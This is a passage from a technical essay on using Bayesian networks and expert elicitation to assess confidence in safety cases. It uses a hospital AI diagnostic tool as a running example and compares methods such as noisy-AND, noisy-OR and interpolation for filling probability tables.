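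A second leg often helps. In one of their examples, either leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12 about the claim, and the two together leave 0.045. But it does not always help, as another example with round numbers shows:

- The specification and the standard are each correct with probability 0.8.
- If the specification is correct, the software has a 50% chance of being perfect. Verification passes 90% of perfect systems and 10% of imperfect ones.
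- If the specification is wrong, the software has a 20% chance of being perfect, and verification always passes it.
- If the standard is wrong, the tests never reveal a failure.

Suppose the system passes 4,602 tests. If there is a 10% chance that the specification and the standard are both wrong, doubt is 0.074 after the tests and falls to 0.062 when the system also passes verification by proof. If the two are always right or wrong together, and everything else is unchanged, the formula of Littlewood and Wright gives a doubt of 0.088 after the tests. Passing verification then increases doubt to 0.104.

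The reason is in the table for verification. A system passes with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 if the specification is correct, and with probability 1 if it is wrong. A pass is therefore twice as likely with a wrong specification, and it raises the probability that the specification is wrong from 0.2 to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33

Systems built to a wrong specification are more likely to be dangerous. If a wrong specification always comes with a wrong standard, the clean test results are no evidence that these systems are safe.

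Littlewood and Wright chose the two "always passes" entries to be cautious. They suggest that links strong enough to cause a reversal may be implausible. But with these numbers, their formula gives a reversal once a wrong specification comes with a wrong standard about 70% of the time. In Bloomfield and Rushby's software-testing network, which also uses invented numbers, the figure is 98% before they add a check on the specification. A strong link does not seem implausible when engineers derive the standard directly from the specification.

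Littlewood and Wright also used a computer search to look for larger reversals. In the most striking one, confidence in the claim is:

| Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|
| None yet | 0.8001 |
| Verification only | 0.9659 |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 0.999627 |
| Both | 0.9671 |

Each leg reduces doubt on its own, but adding verification to the tests makes doubt about 88 times larger. The cause is the same as before, only more extreme. The assessor starts out almost certain that the specification is correct but gives the software only about a 1% chance of being perfect. The software is then roughly 118 times as likely to pass verification if the specification is wrong as if it is correct.

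This example is weak evidence about practice. It came from a search for oddities, and Littlewood and Wright concede that some of the parameter values do not resemble what an expert would believe about a real system. They leave open whether real experts' tables would produce such reversals. They also leave open whether a reversal is a mistake, because it can be rational to become suspicious of a pass when the test is hard to pass on merit but easy to pass because of a fault.

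Reasonable entries in a table can together have consequences that the person who chose them does not foresee and might reject. Littlewood and Wright did not expect the reversals in their own network, which has only six nodes. They found them because they had worked out the formulas. If they had entered one set of numbers and read off one result, as most users of such software do, they would probably have missed the reversals.

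### The dispute over false precision

People in this debate disagree about whether writing a belief as a number does more good or harm, but none of them thinks a figure like 0.9428 is a measurement.

Graydon and Holloway argue that a numerical method that works no better than a verbal one may be more dangerous, because readers tend to trust it more. They fear that its appearance of rigour will lead decision-makers to believe what Littlewood has called "superficially plausible nonsense". They also reject the defence that calculation is at least systematic. A method that always reported medium confidence would be systematic but uninformative.

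Bloomfield and Rushby think numbers can sharpen a decision if people use them carefully. They give one historical case for each side, the Challenger disaster and the Bay of Pigs invasion, which the first section described.

The Challenger disaster shows that a number can displace a well-founded worry. A manager could not see from the figure how much it left out. It is less clear that the case supports using words instead, because the engineers had expressed their concern in words and the managers preferred the numbers.

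The Bay of Pigs shows that words can hide a disagreement. If the assessors had written "30%" instead of "fair chance", readers would have known what they believed. But the number would not have made the estimate correct, or shown whether there was any good reason for it.

The two cases are compatible, because a number conveys a judgement better than a phrase does but adds no support for it. The hospital's two tables show exactly where its assessors disagree, which "fairly confident" would have hidden. But if the board receives only one assessor's result, it cannot see that disagreement, and the number itself is no evidence that the judgement is sound. Rounding helps little, because even to one decimal place the assessors' results are 0.9 and 0.8.

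Two anecdotes are not enough to show how often numbers mislead or help people. To find out, Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether different people who apply a method to the same argument get similar results, whether different but acceptable arguments for the same system give similar results, and whether systems with low calculated confidence have more accidents. The last check would be difficult because accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential.

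The closest thing in their review to the first of these checks is an experiment by Cyra and Górski on a method that uses Dempster–Shafer theory. They asked 31 master's students to assess the conclusions of simple, single-step arguments, and then to reassess some of them. A student's first and second answers typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 steps on the verbal scale, depending on the type of argument. Assessors with different training, working on a full safety case, could easily differ from each other by more.

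## Choosing who supplies which judgement

The hospital's second assessor entered 0.60 in a row where the first had entered 0.90. They may have disagreed about how often the tool harms patients when clinicians miss its errors, or only about what "acceptably safe" means. More evidence could resolve a disagreement about the tool, but someone has to decide what "acceptably safe" means, and neither assessor has special authority to do so.

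Experts should answer questions of fact. Questions of value, such as what counts as harm, how much of it is acceptable and how much confidence is enough, should be decided by the stakeholders who bear the risk or are accountable for it. Stakeholders include everyone who operates, regulates, uses or is affected by the system, and some are also experts on particular facts.

### Sorting the judgements

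An assessor can sort the judgements in a network in five steps:

1. List everything that someone has to decide: what each statement means, which arrows to draw, what goes in each table, and how much confidence the decision requires.
2. For each item, imagine that everyone had complete and accurate records of what the system did and would do. If the records would end any disagreement, the question is one of fact. If people could still disagree, it involves values.
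3. Split any question that mixes the two. "Does the tool miss too many cancers?" becomes "How many does it miss?" and "How many are too many?"
4. Assign each question to people by name, and write down why they are suitable.
5. Agree the definitions in writing before asking anyone for a probability.

For the hospital, the result might look like this:

| Judgement | Kind | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
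| What "acceptably safe" means | Value | Patients, hospital board, regulator |
| Confidence needed to deploy the tool | Value | Hospital board and regulator, after consulting patients |
| Probability that the test data represent the hospital's patients (A) | Fact | Statisticians and staff who know the patient records |
| Probability that clinicians catch the tool's errors (B) | Fact | Clinicians and audit staff |
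| The four entries in the table for S | Fact, once S has a definition | Clinicians, statisticians and patient-safety staff |

Estimating the probability of B requires both clinicians and audit staff. Clinicians know whether they have time to check the tool's output and what makes them overrule it. But a clinician who misses an error may never hear about it, whereas audit staff can compare the tool's output with later diagnoses.

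According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014), people learn to judge probabilities well only if they regularly, quickly and reliably find out what happened. Weather forecasters get this feedback, but life insurance underwriters often wait years for a claim and never learn what happened to the applicants they rejected. One study cited in the guidance found that underwriters' risk assessments were about as biased as those of students with no experience of the work.

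Patients can also be experts on some facts. They may know better than hospital staff whether people with poor English understand a letter calling them back for a second scan.

### Why the definition comes first

Suppose the board defines "acceptably safe" as "no worse overall than current practice", and patients then ask for "no patient group worse off". A tool can meet the first definition but fail the second. Say the hospital now misses the disease in 10 of every 100 patients who have it, whichever group they belong to. With the tool, it would miss 6 in 100 in a group that makes up 80% of these patients, and 14 in 100 in the remaining group. The overall miss rate would fall to 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 14 = 7.6 in 100, but the smaller group would be worse off.

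The new definition is harder to meet, because if no group is worse off, patients overall can't be worse off either. No entry in the table for S can therefore rise, and how far each one falls depends on the row. For the top row, where the data are representative and clinicians catch errors, suppose the hospital recognises ten patient groups and an expert is 99% sure, for each group, that the tool leaves it no worse off. If the groups are independent, the probability that this holds for all ten is 0.99^10, or about 0.90. The fall may be much larger where the test data are unrepresentative, because the groups missing from the data are the ones most likely to be worse off.

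With invented entries of 0.90, 0.75, 0.40 and 0.05, confidence in S becomes

0.72 × 0.90 + 0.18 × 0.75 + 0.08 × 0.40 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.816

Confidence has dropped from 0.9428 although nobody has learned anything new about the tool. If half the panel used one definition and half used the other, the average of their answers would not fit either definition.

Even "no patient group worse off" is too vague to use. The stakeholders must list the groups, choose a period for comparison and say which harms count. A tool that finds more cancers may also lead to more biopsies of healthy people, and no clinical fact determines how many needless biopsies are worth one earlier diagnosis. EFSA advises asking about quantities that someone could in principle observe, and specifying the place, period and units. For the hospital, a usable definition might be: "In a year of use here, the tool would not raise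 the rate of missed cancers or of needless biopsies above last year's rate in any of the ten listed groups."

Some stakeholders may want more than this. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a safety case for an AI system should argue that benefits and remaining risks fall fairly on everyone affected, that no group bears only risk, and that the system does not entrench existing inequalities. A tool that greatly helps patients who already get good care and does nothing for the rest leaves no group worse off, but it widens the gap between the two groups. Stakeholders should again judge whether that makes the tool unacceptable.

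The required level of confidence also needs a written justification. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from a British network of safety engineers, recommends that a case state and justify its acceptance criteria for both the system's performance and the assessors' confidence. If the hospital writes down its 95% threshold before anyone calculates a result, it can't adjust the threshold to fit the result.

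### Selecting the panel

EFSA identifies the knowledge a question requires before looking for people. Its planners draw up a grid with kinds of knowledge down the side and roles, such as trader, inspector and scientist, across the top. They mark each kind of knowledge as essential or desirable, then look for enough people to cover the essential rows. Skill with probabilities is only desirable, because training can supply it.

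The worked example in the guidance concerns bacteria in an imported food. Its planners decide that practical knowledge of how companies transport the food matters more than theoretical knowledge of the bacterium. They look for a trader, a microbiologist, a food scientist, a border inspector and two quality inspectors. The trader joins the discussion as an adviser on transport but need not give numbers, since a trader may never have measured the bacterium.

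The hospital could do something similar with two radiologists, a radiographer, an audit lead, a medical statistician and a patient-safety officer. An engineer from the developer could explain to the panel how the company tested the tool, but supply no probabilities, so that the developer's interests don't influence the entries.

Finding good candidates is harder than describing them. EFSA lists job title, confidence, media presence and an employer's reputation as unreliable signs of expertise. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, a guide to one elicitation method for researchers who run trials in rare diseases, warns that even years of practice or publications on the topic may be weak evidence of good judgement.

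Most recommendations for panel size fall between five and ten people. Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021), in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, compared 16 sets of guidelines and found agreement on that range. They set a minimum of five for their own field, health technology assessment. EFSA also recommends at least five, and quotes a researcher who had run more than 20 panels and thought going beyond 8 to 15 people added cost without changing the findings much. These figures rest largely on experience. Bojke and colleagues found little empirical evidence for almost any choice in elicitation design, so a hospital with four well-chosen experts should not recruit a poorly informed fifth just to reach the minimum.

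Independence from the developer matters because people who build or buy a system usually hope for a particular result. SCSC quotes Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review of the 2006 loss of a British military aircraft over Afghanistan, as saying that safety cases tend to give "the answer that the customer or designer wants". The hospital is a customer, so a radiologist who campaigned for the hospital to buy the tool has an interest to declare, as does a paid consultant to the developer. Bojke and colleagues recommend minimising conflicts of interest, recording any that remain, and including experts who did not help design the elicitation.

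Published studies often fail to report their experts' conflicts of interest. The systematic review *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment* found that none of the studies it took from the wider literature reported them. It also examined appraisals from NICE, the body that advises the NHS in England on which treatments to fund. Only two of these stated that this information had been collected, and the public documents did not include it.

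Recruitment through personal contacts can also narrow a panel. *Understanding current UK practice for the incidental identification of vertebral fragility fractures* describes a study similar to the hospital example. It concerned how often clinicians spot spinal fractures in CT scans taken for other reasons. The team found its eight experts partly through its own collaborations, and seven of them were also academic researchers. Its definition of an expert included researchers who develop machine-learning tools to detect these fractures. Such researchers know the subject well, but a hospital deciding whether to buy one of the tools would want to know which of the experts, if any, develop them.

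One remedy is to recruit people who are likely to disagree. EFSA suggests asking each candidate to name "counter-experts" with opposing views. *Pain score distribution*, a study of two operations for broken elbows, balanced surgeons who mainly used one operation against surgeons who mainly used the other, and asked all of them to declare their interests. The declarations are still necessary because balance helps only if the two sides' biases are about equally strong, which is hard to check.

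Someone also has to record dissent, ideally the person who runs the session, provided that they supply no probabilities and work for neither the developer nor the hospital department that wants the tool. For complex or contentious questions, EFSA strongly recommends a neutral outsider in this role. The record should give each dissenter's figure and reasons in words that the dissenter has approved. If nobody dissents, EFSA suggests recording that too, along with any known views that nobody on the panel held. SCSC wants whoever is responsible for the system to consider the case against its safety alongside the case for it, so the dissent should reach the hospital's board, not only the author of the safety case.

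All this takes time, and even EFSA's working groups often use a less demanding "semi-formal" procedure in which their own members act as the experts (Sahlin, 2024, *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation*). That is reasonable for an entry that hardly affects the result. If an entry could decide whether the hospital deploys the tool, someone other than the people writing the assessment should also supply numbers for it.

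### Evidence from water management

Environmental researchers have long involved stakeholders in building Bayesian networks, often where people were already in dispute. *Evaluation of Bayesian Networks in Participatory Water Resources Management* (Zorrilla, Carmona and colleagues, 2010) describes work in Spain's Upper Guadiana Basin, where farmers' pumping had lowered the groundwater and dried out wetlands. Twenty people took part: six representing farmers, four from environmental groups, four from the regional agricultural authority, two from the river authority, and four consultants and outside researchers.

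The participants helped to choose the variables and arrows, working first in two separate groups, each of people with fairly similar views. The researchers merged the results and began to fill in the tables. They then interviewed ten participants to check the structure and find missing data, and brought everyone together to discuss the remaining probabilities. A final meeting reviewed the results. A participant who attended every stage and gave an interview would have spent 14 hours on the work. This does not include five meetings that the researchers had held over the previous two years, which had done much to calm the conflict.

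The finished network gave the groundwater only a 25–40% chance of recovering by 2027, even if the authorities fully carried out a plan costing €5.5 billion. Recovery would also halve the region's agricultural output. The river authority had launched the plan, yet its representatives helped to produce this unwelcome forecast. That is some evidence that the discussion did not just produce what the most powerful participants wanted, though the forecast may have suited farmers who opposed the plan.

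The study can't show how much participation changed that forecast. Participants corrected the network over several rounds, so it differed from the first draft, but the researchers didn't build a second network without them for comparison. Zorrilla and colleagues treat the participants' view that the results were realistic as a form of validation, but it is weak because the same people had supplied many of the inputs.

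A project in the Kongulai water catchment divided the work more sharply. *Participatory Development of a Bayesian Network Model for Catchment-based Water Resource Management* reports that all the stakeholders helped to build the conceptual model, but only a smaller group of water professionals supplied the numbers. Stakeholder representatives then discussed the model and its scenarios, and the wider group accepted its recommendations. The hospital could similarly ask patients to help decide what the network covers and to question the result, without asking them to estimate how often radiologists miss errors. The Kongulai project shows that people may accept numbers they did not supply if they helped to frame the question, but not that the numbers were accurate.

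### Bargaining over facts and smuggling in values

Some engineers will object that stakeholders in the discussion will bargain over the facts, and this is a real danger. Suppose a patient representative on the hospital's panel believes that the entry for representative data and inattentive clinicians should be 0.90, but says 0.60 to be on the safe side. If the panel adopts that figure, confidence falls from 0.9428 to 0.8888, and the board can't tell that the fall reflects caution rather than knowledge. If the board has also set a high threshold out of caution, it has counted the same concern twice.

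The cautious entry, which nobody believed, would also distort the advice on where to spend money. With this entry, ensuring representative data would raise confidence to only 0.912, while ensuring vigilant clinicians would raise it to 0.971, so the hospital would spend its money on vigilance.

Developers and managers can bias an entry too, so excluding patients would not solve this. Instead, everyone should have a separate place to express caution. A patient who wants more protection can argue for a stricter definition of S or a higher threshold, where the board can see the request and respond to it. Experts should give their honest best estimate, with no safety margin, privately and before any discussion. However, EFSA warns that elicitation is not designed to resolve hidden conflicts. Organisers who know of a conflict that could lead people to answer strategically should reconsider who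 is on the panel.

The opposite objection is that experts present their own values as facts. A radiologist who thinks of harm as missed cancers may call the tool safe without considering needless biopsies. Someone who defines "clinicians catch the tool's errors" as catching nine errors in ten has decided which failures the network leaves out. Experts may do this without noticing. EFSA observes that organisations such as health and social services can encourage caution in their staff, while others, such as financial firms, can encourage risk-taking.

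Written definitions prevent the most obvious cases, and stakeholders can catch others by reading the experts' reasons. Burr and Leslie (2021) go further in *Ethical Assurance*, arguing that an assurance case about ethical goals, such as fairness, lacks moral legitimacy unless stakeholders have helped to make it. That is a good reason to involve patients in defining S, but not in estimating error rates, because legitimacy does not make the estimates more accurate.

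Facts and values can't be separated completely. A statistician may want more evidence before calling the test data representative when the consequences of being wrong are worse. It is still worth trying to separate them, because the hospital then knows whether to respond to a disagreement by collecting data or by making a decision.

### Who sets and audits the numbers for AI

Frontier AI developers usually decide for themselves whether to deploy, so they both supply the facts and decide what risk is acceptable, although much of that risk falls on other people.

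*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) outlines one way to divide these roles. Regulators would require developers to model how their systems could cause harm and to estimate its likelihood and severity. Independent experts would audit the risk models, and regulators would compare the results with preset limits before allowing deployment. The paper presents this as one option among several and leaves the limits to democratic deliberation. It also lists unanswered questions for governments, including who should do the modelling, who should audit it and whether the results should be public.

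The proposal gives value judgements to public bodies and leaves the first estimates with the developer. This is sensible in terms of knowledge, because outsiders often lack access to the models and so few of them know enough to make those estimates. But if the developer also chooses the experts, it can influence the table without altering any answers. An audit should therefore cover the arithmetic, who was on the panel, what interests they declared, which definitions they used and who dissented.

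Deciding who speaks for the people at risk is harder for a general-purpose model than for a hospital tool. A hospital can invite some of its patients to a meeting, but a developer whose model has a billion users has no comparable way to consult them. Habli and colleagues allow representatives, such as regulators, to accept trade-offs on behalf of those affected. This may be the only practical arrangement for frontier AI, but it works only if the regulator sets its limits independently of the companies, and many of the people who understand the technology well enough to advise on those limits work for the companies.

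Developers' staff could advise an outside panel, as the trader does in EFSA's example, and let the panel set the probabilities. The panel would still depend on what the advisers chose to show it. For a table entry that could decide whether a model is deployed, the auditors need to see the original test records, including those of tests that went badly.

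## Reducing the number of judgements needed

The more entries a table has, the less thought a panel can give to each one. The hospital's table for S has only four entries because S has only two parents. Suppose the panel decides that six conditions matter instead:

- The patients in the test data are of similar ages to the hospital's.
- They have a similar mix of illnesses.
- Clinicians have time to check the tool's output.
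- Clinicians know what kinds of error the tool makes.
- The developer tests each software update before releasing it.
- The hospital's computer network rarely fails.

With six parents, S would need 64 entries in its table. One of them would be the probability that the tool is acceptably safe when the ages match but the illnesses don't, clinicians know the tool's errors but have no time to look for them, the developer tests its updates, and the computer network keeps failing. Few people could give a considered estimate of that probability, let alone of the other 63.

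The panel can make the table smaller by removing parents, grouping them under new nodes or giving nodes fewer states. If the table is still too large, the panel can use a formula to fill it from a few numbers. Drury, Barons and Smith recommend a similar order in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (2025). Changing the diagram first makes sense because experts can discuss the changes in ordinary language and see what each one leaves out, while the assumptions in a formula are harder to notice.

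### Changing the diagram

Removing a two-state parent halves the table. The panel can drop the condition of the computer network if the tool stops working when the network fails and radiologists then read the scans as they did before. This leaves 32 entries. Drury and colleagues think experts can rank parents by influence without much difficulty, but they warn that removing an influential parent can distort the table badly, and that this is hard to detect when nobody knows the true values.

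The panel can also drop the software updates as a parent, which leaves sixteen entries. The table still includes the risk of a bad update, because the assessor set the best-case entry at 0.99 rather than 1 partly to allow for one. The drawback is that the hospital cannot enter anything it later learns about the updates into the network.

Of the other four conditions, ages and illnesses bear on A, the claim that the test data represent the hospital's patients, and time and knowledge bear on B, the claim that clinicians catch the tool's errors. If the panel places A and B between these conditions and S, the network needs three tables of four entries each, or 12 entries in all. If the panel also defines A as true when both ages and illnesses match and false otherwise, that definition fixes the table for A, and only eight entries need judgement.

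An intermediate node passes on only its own state, so once A is false, S has the same probability whether the ages or the illnesses made it false. The network also can't represent the fact that clinicians' knowledge helps more with unfamiliar illnesses than with unfamiliar ages. Drury and colleagues therefore advise grouping the parents that interact most strongly.

Using fewer states can reduce the number of judgements even further. The node for the design process in the nuclear network described earlier had five parents and needed 648 judgements. With two states for every node, it would have needed 32. *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Blomaard, Nane and Hanea, 2025) mentions a network about British bees whose builders reduced each parent to two states so that their ten experts could finish in time.

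Giving a variable fewer states reduces the number of judgements but makes each one coarser. If B is true whenever clinicians catch at least 90% of the tool's errors, the same table entry covers a ward that catches 90% and one that catches 99.9%. The panel should set the boundary between states where crossing it would matter to the decision.

### Noisy-AND and noisy-OR

Once the diagram is as simple as the panel can honestly make it, a formula can fill the tables that are still too large. Hobbs and Lloyd, who proposed writing safety arguments as Bayesian networks, use two formulas called noisy-AND and noisy-OR. Diemert and Weber describe what the assessor has to choose at each step of the argument:

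- The formula. Noisy-AND is for a claim that needs all its supports, and noisy-OR is for a claim that any one of them can support.
- The leak, *k*. In noisy-AND, this is the doubt that remains when every support is true. In noisy-OR, it is the confidence that remains when every support is false.
- A weight, *v*, for each parent. This is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly the parent affects the child.

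Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, give the formulas. For a single entry in a table, they amount to:

Noisy-AND: P = (1 − *k*) × the product of (1 − *v*) over all the false parents

Noisy-OR: P = 1 − (1 − *k*) × the product of (1 − *v*) over all the true parents

A table with ten parents then needs ten weights and a leak, or 11 numbers instead of 1,024.

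In one of the examples that Hobbs and colleagues give, two pieces of evidence support the claim that an algorithm is correct. Engineers are 90% confident in the test results, but the tests could never cover every case, so their weight is only 0.17. A formal proof would settle the matter and has a weight of 1, but nobody has checked it, so confidence in the proof is 50%. With noisy-OR and no leak, confidence in the claim is

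1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.17) × (1 − 0.5 × 1) = 0.58

Becoming certain of the test results would raise this only to 0.585, whereas a successful check of the proof would raise it to 1, so the engineers should check the proof.

The hospital's claim seems to need both its supports, so an assessor might choose noisy-AND and fit it to the first three entries of the original table:

- When A and B are both true, 1 − *k* = 0.99, so the leak is 0.01.
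- When only B is false, 0.99 × (1 − *v*) = 0.90, so the weight of B is 0.091.
- When only A is false, 0.99 × (1 − *v*) = 0.80, so the weight of A is 0.192.

The formula then supplies the fourth entry:

0.90 × 0.80 / 0.99 = 0.727

The assessor had intended 0.20. The error raises confidence in S only from 0.943 to 0.953, because both supports are false in just 2% of cases. That would still take the tool past the hospital's 95% threshold. The error matters much more if audits find that the test data are unrepresentative and that clinicians miss the tool's errors. The network would then give 73% confidence that the tool is acceptably safe, although the assessor's own figure is 20%.

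### The assumption responsible

Under noisy-AND, losing B (the clinicians' vigilance) removes the same share of confidence whatever the state of A (representative data). In the hospital's table, that share is 9%, because losing B when A holds lowers confidence from 0.99 to 0.90. But each support partly makes up for the loss of the other, because representative data suggest that the tool makes few errors here and vigilant clinicians catch those it does make. A constant share would be right only if the two problems did harm in separate ways. When the data are unrepresentative, losing the clinicians' vigilance should remove 75% of the remaining confidence, taking it from 0.80 to 0.20.

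Statisticians call the assumption independence of causal influences. It means that each parent affects the child through its own mechanism, which works the same way whatever the states of the other parents. This differs from the independence of A and B, which concerns how often they are true together. For example, two safeguards can fail for unrelated reasons, but losing both at the same time can still be disastrous.

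Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures*, consider the assumption too strong for most complex systems. It is especially doubtful in safety engineering, where designers add safeguards that back each other up.

Noisy-OR suits the hospital better. When it is fitted to the last three entries, it has a leak of 0.20 and weights of 0.875 for A and 0.75 for B. This makes the top entry 1 − 0.8 × 0.125 × 0.25 = 0.975, close to the intended 0.99. Confidence in S is 0.932, about as far from 0.943 as the noisy-AND result, because the small error is in the most probable row. But no entry is wrong by more than 0.015. To choose between the formulas, an assessor should ask whether one support can largely make up for the loss of another, even if the argument joins them with "and".

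Drury and colleagues also propose a repair in which parents that interact share a mechanism, and only the separate groups have to act independently. Suppose the hospital restored the software updates as a third parent of S. The panel could judge all four combinations of A and B directly, then add one weight for untested updates. A weight of 0.1 would multiply each of the four entries by 0.9 when the developer fails to test its updates. The panel would supply five numbers instead of eight and keep its figure of 0.20.

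This works for the hospital because the four entries still have a clear meaning. They describe how safe the tool is when the developer does test its updates. In other networks, a shared mechanism may not correspond to anything in the world, and Drury and colleagues acknowledge that questions about its probability are then ambiguous.

Filling each table by formula also doesn't add arrows that are missing between different parts of the argument. Hobbs and colleagues wrote an example safety case for a train control system, with 58 claims and 42 items of evidence, and looked for people and equipment shared by several items of evidence. One reviewer had approved almost all the verification reports. Doubting that reviewer's approvals reduced confidence in the top claim by 68%, although the argument had no node for the reviewer.

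### Ranked nodes

In their basic form, noisy-AND and noisy-OR handle only two-state nodes. For nodes with ordered states, such as "low", "medium" and "high", engineers often use the ranked nodes method. The NASA drone network described earlier uses a version in which the weighted average of the parents' values sets the centre of the child's bell curve. In the general method, the assessor chooses the curve's variance separately and can replace the average with another rule for combining the parents' values.

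Averaging can mask a failed component, as the drone example showed, and it also cannot reproduce the hospital's table. With two states, each covers half of the scale from 0 to 1, so the midpoint of "false" is 0.25 and that of "true" is 0.75. The curve for two false parents is therefore the mirror image of the curve for two true ones, and the first and last entries must add up to 1. If the first is 0.99, the last is 0.01 instead of 0.20. The two middle entries must also add up to 1, so if one is 0.90, the other is 0.10 instead of 0.80. A rule that favoured the better parent could raise the middle entries but not the last one.

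The inputs are also hard to supply. Experts have to find the weights and the variance by trial and error, which Blomaard and colleagues consider one of the method's main flaws. They propose asking experts for some complete rows instead, and using software to find the weights and variance that best fit those rows.

### Interpolation between anchors

With interpolation, experts judge a few rows, called anchors, and a formula fills in the rest. In the simplest version, they judge the best and worst rows and give the parents weights that add up to 1. For a yes-or-no child, each entry is

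P = worst + *W* × (best − worst)

where *W* is the total weight of the parents that are true. With anchors of 0.99 and 0.20 and equal weights, both of the hospital's middle entries are 0.595. Other weights would not solve the problem, because the middle entries always add up to 1.19, while the assessor's own figures add up to 1.70. Each parent makes a fixed contribution, so the formula can't express the belief that one good support is nearly enough.

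The formulas go wrong in different rows of the hospital's table:

| A | B | Intended | Noisy-AND | Noisy-OR | Ranked nodes | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.975 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| true | false | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.595 |
| false | true | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.595 |
| false | false | 0.20 | 0.727 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Confidence in S | | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.932 | 0.883 | 0.872 |

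With only four entries, the hospital has no need for any of these formulas and should ask its panel for all four.

More elaborate versions handle children with several states. *Relieving the Elicitation Burden of Bayesian Belief Networks* describes one that joins a limited number of assessments with straight-line segments. Another, InterBeta, fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, to each of the two anchor rows. Two parameters, *α* and *β*, set the shape of the curve. A row with weight *W* then gets

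*α* = *W* × *α*(best) + (1 − *W*) × *α*(worst)

and the same formula gives *β*. Cutting the resulting curve into equal bands turns it back into probabilities, one for each state of the child.

The worst row is an awkward anchor for a safety case because hardly anyone has seen a system whose supports have all failed. Blomaard and colleagues suggest letting experts choose one good row and one bad row they know about, and extending the formula beyond them. In their tests, this usually worked best when the two rows were very different. But in a safety case, no expert would have judged the rows beyond the bad anchor, which describe the worst failures.

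Functional interpolation handles interactions between parents better because experts judge every combination of the parents' best and worst states. The formula fills in only the intermediate rows. With three parents of three states each, experts judge 8 of the 27 rows. If all the parents have two states, as in most safety arguments, experts must judge every row and the method saves no judgements.

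### How well the methods reproduce known tables

*Methods for building Conditional Probability Tables of Bayesian Belief Networks* (Mkrtchyan, Podofillini and Dang, 2016) compared five methods, including functional interpolation and an early form of ranked nodes, for human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely people are to make errors under given conditions. On two simple examples, the methods had trouble representing interactions among several factors and differing degrees of uncertainty about the factors' effects. Functional interpolation had the least trouble, but the number of judgements it needs grows exponentially with the size of the model.

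Blomaard and colleagues tested InterBeta, ranked nodes and functional interpolation on 34 tables that experts had already filled in completely, from studies of bees, household food security and polar bears. The largest table had 288 entries in 72 rows. For that table, InterBeta with a weight for each parent needed 11 numbers and gave the same most probable state as the experts in 55 rows (76%). Ranked nodes needed 16 numbers and matched the experts in 57% of rows, while functional interpolation needed 32 and matched them in at most 71%.

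No method performed best on every table. On another of the polar bear tables, functional interpolation agreed with the experts in 94% of rows, compared with 75% for InterBeta with parent weights. Extra judgements did not always help. When Blomaard and colleagues added a middle anchor to InterBeta for the largest table, the overall fit became worse.

Drury and colleagues tested changes to the diagram on a table learned from about 205,000 Spanish health records. It gives the probability of anxiety for 24 combinations of sex, hypertension, depression and sleep duration. Dividing their total errors by 24 gives the average error per row:

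| Method | Numbers needed | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one parent | 12 | 0.027 |
| Combine two parents by logic | 8 | 0.021 |
| Combine all parents by logic | 2 | 0.053 |
| Separate mechanism for each parent | 9 | 0.023 |
| Shared mechanism for interacting parents | 14 | 0.015 |

Drury and colleagues' scores show that combining two parents by logic was more accurate than using separate mechanisms, although they write that separate mechanisms fitted better. Combining the parents also took less effort. Both results are encouraging for a panel that would rather discuss the diagram than estimate weights.

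Depression was the best parent to remove. Many clinicians would probably have kept it, because depression and anxiety often occur together, so experts may find it harder to identify the least influential parent than Drury and colleagues expect.

These errors are the smallest each method could achieve, because Drury and colleagues, like Blomaard and colleagues, used software to find the inputs that best matched a table they already had. Experts would have to supply the inputs without such a table to match. But experts filling in hundreds of entries get tired, so a few careful judgements and an imperfect formula might still come closer to the truth than a table filled in entry by entry. Testing this would require several groups of experts to use different methods on the same problem, which Blomaard and colleagues recommend as a next step.

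An average error can also hide a large error in the entry that matters most in a safety case. Noisy-AND gives exactly the right value for three of the hospital's four entries but is wrong by 0.53 on the fourth.

### How long the work takes

Diemert and Weber estimate how much work Hobbs and Lloyd's method would take for an argument of about 350 nodes, with 226 argument steps and 132 items of evidence. In the worst case, they count 971 decisions, about 840 about the argument steps and the rest about the evidence. On average, they expect 480 decisions and 14 hours of work.

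The average assumes that software supplies the leak and equal weights for 80% of the steps, so the assessor only has to choose between noisy-AND and noisy-OR. It also allows half a minute for each decision about a step. All 226 steps would take less than three hours, and assessing the evidence, at five minutes an item, would take the other 11 hours. Diemert and Weber chose these times by intuition and call the results rough illustrations.

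An expert can accept a default in half a minute, but needs longer to estimate how much confidence a claim should lose when one of its supports is false and to write down the reason. At ten minutes each, the 840 worst-case step decisions would take one person about 140 hours, and a panel of five about 700 person-hours.

Defaults save this time by leaving the judgements out. Under the noisy-AND default, each of two parents gets a weight of 0.5. With no leak, the claim keeps 50% confidence when one support is false and 25% when both are. With ten parents, each weight is 0.1, and the claim keeps 35% confidence when all ten supports are false. Applied to the hospital, the default gives confidence of 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, which is low enough to stop the tool's deployment although nobody has judged how much either support matters. (Diemert and Weber print a default leak of 1, but by their own definition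 that would make every noisy-AND claim certainly false, so they presumably mean zero.)

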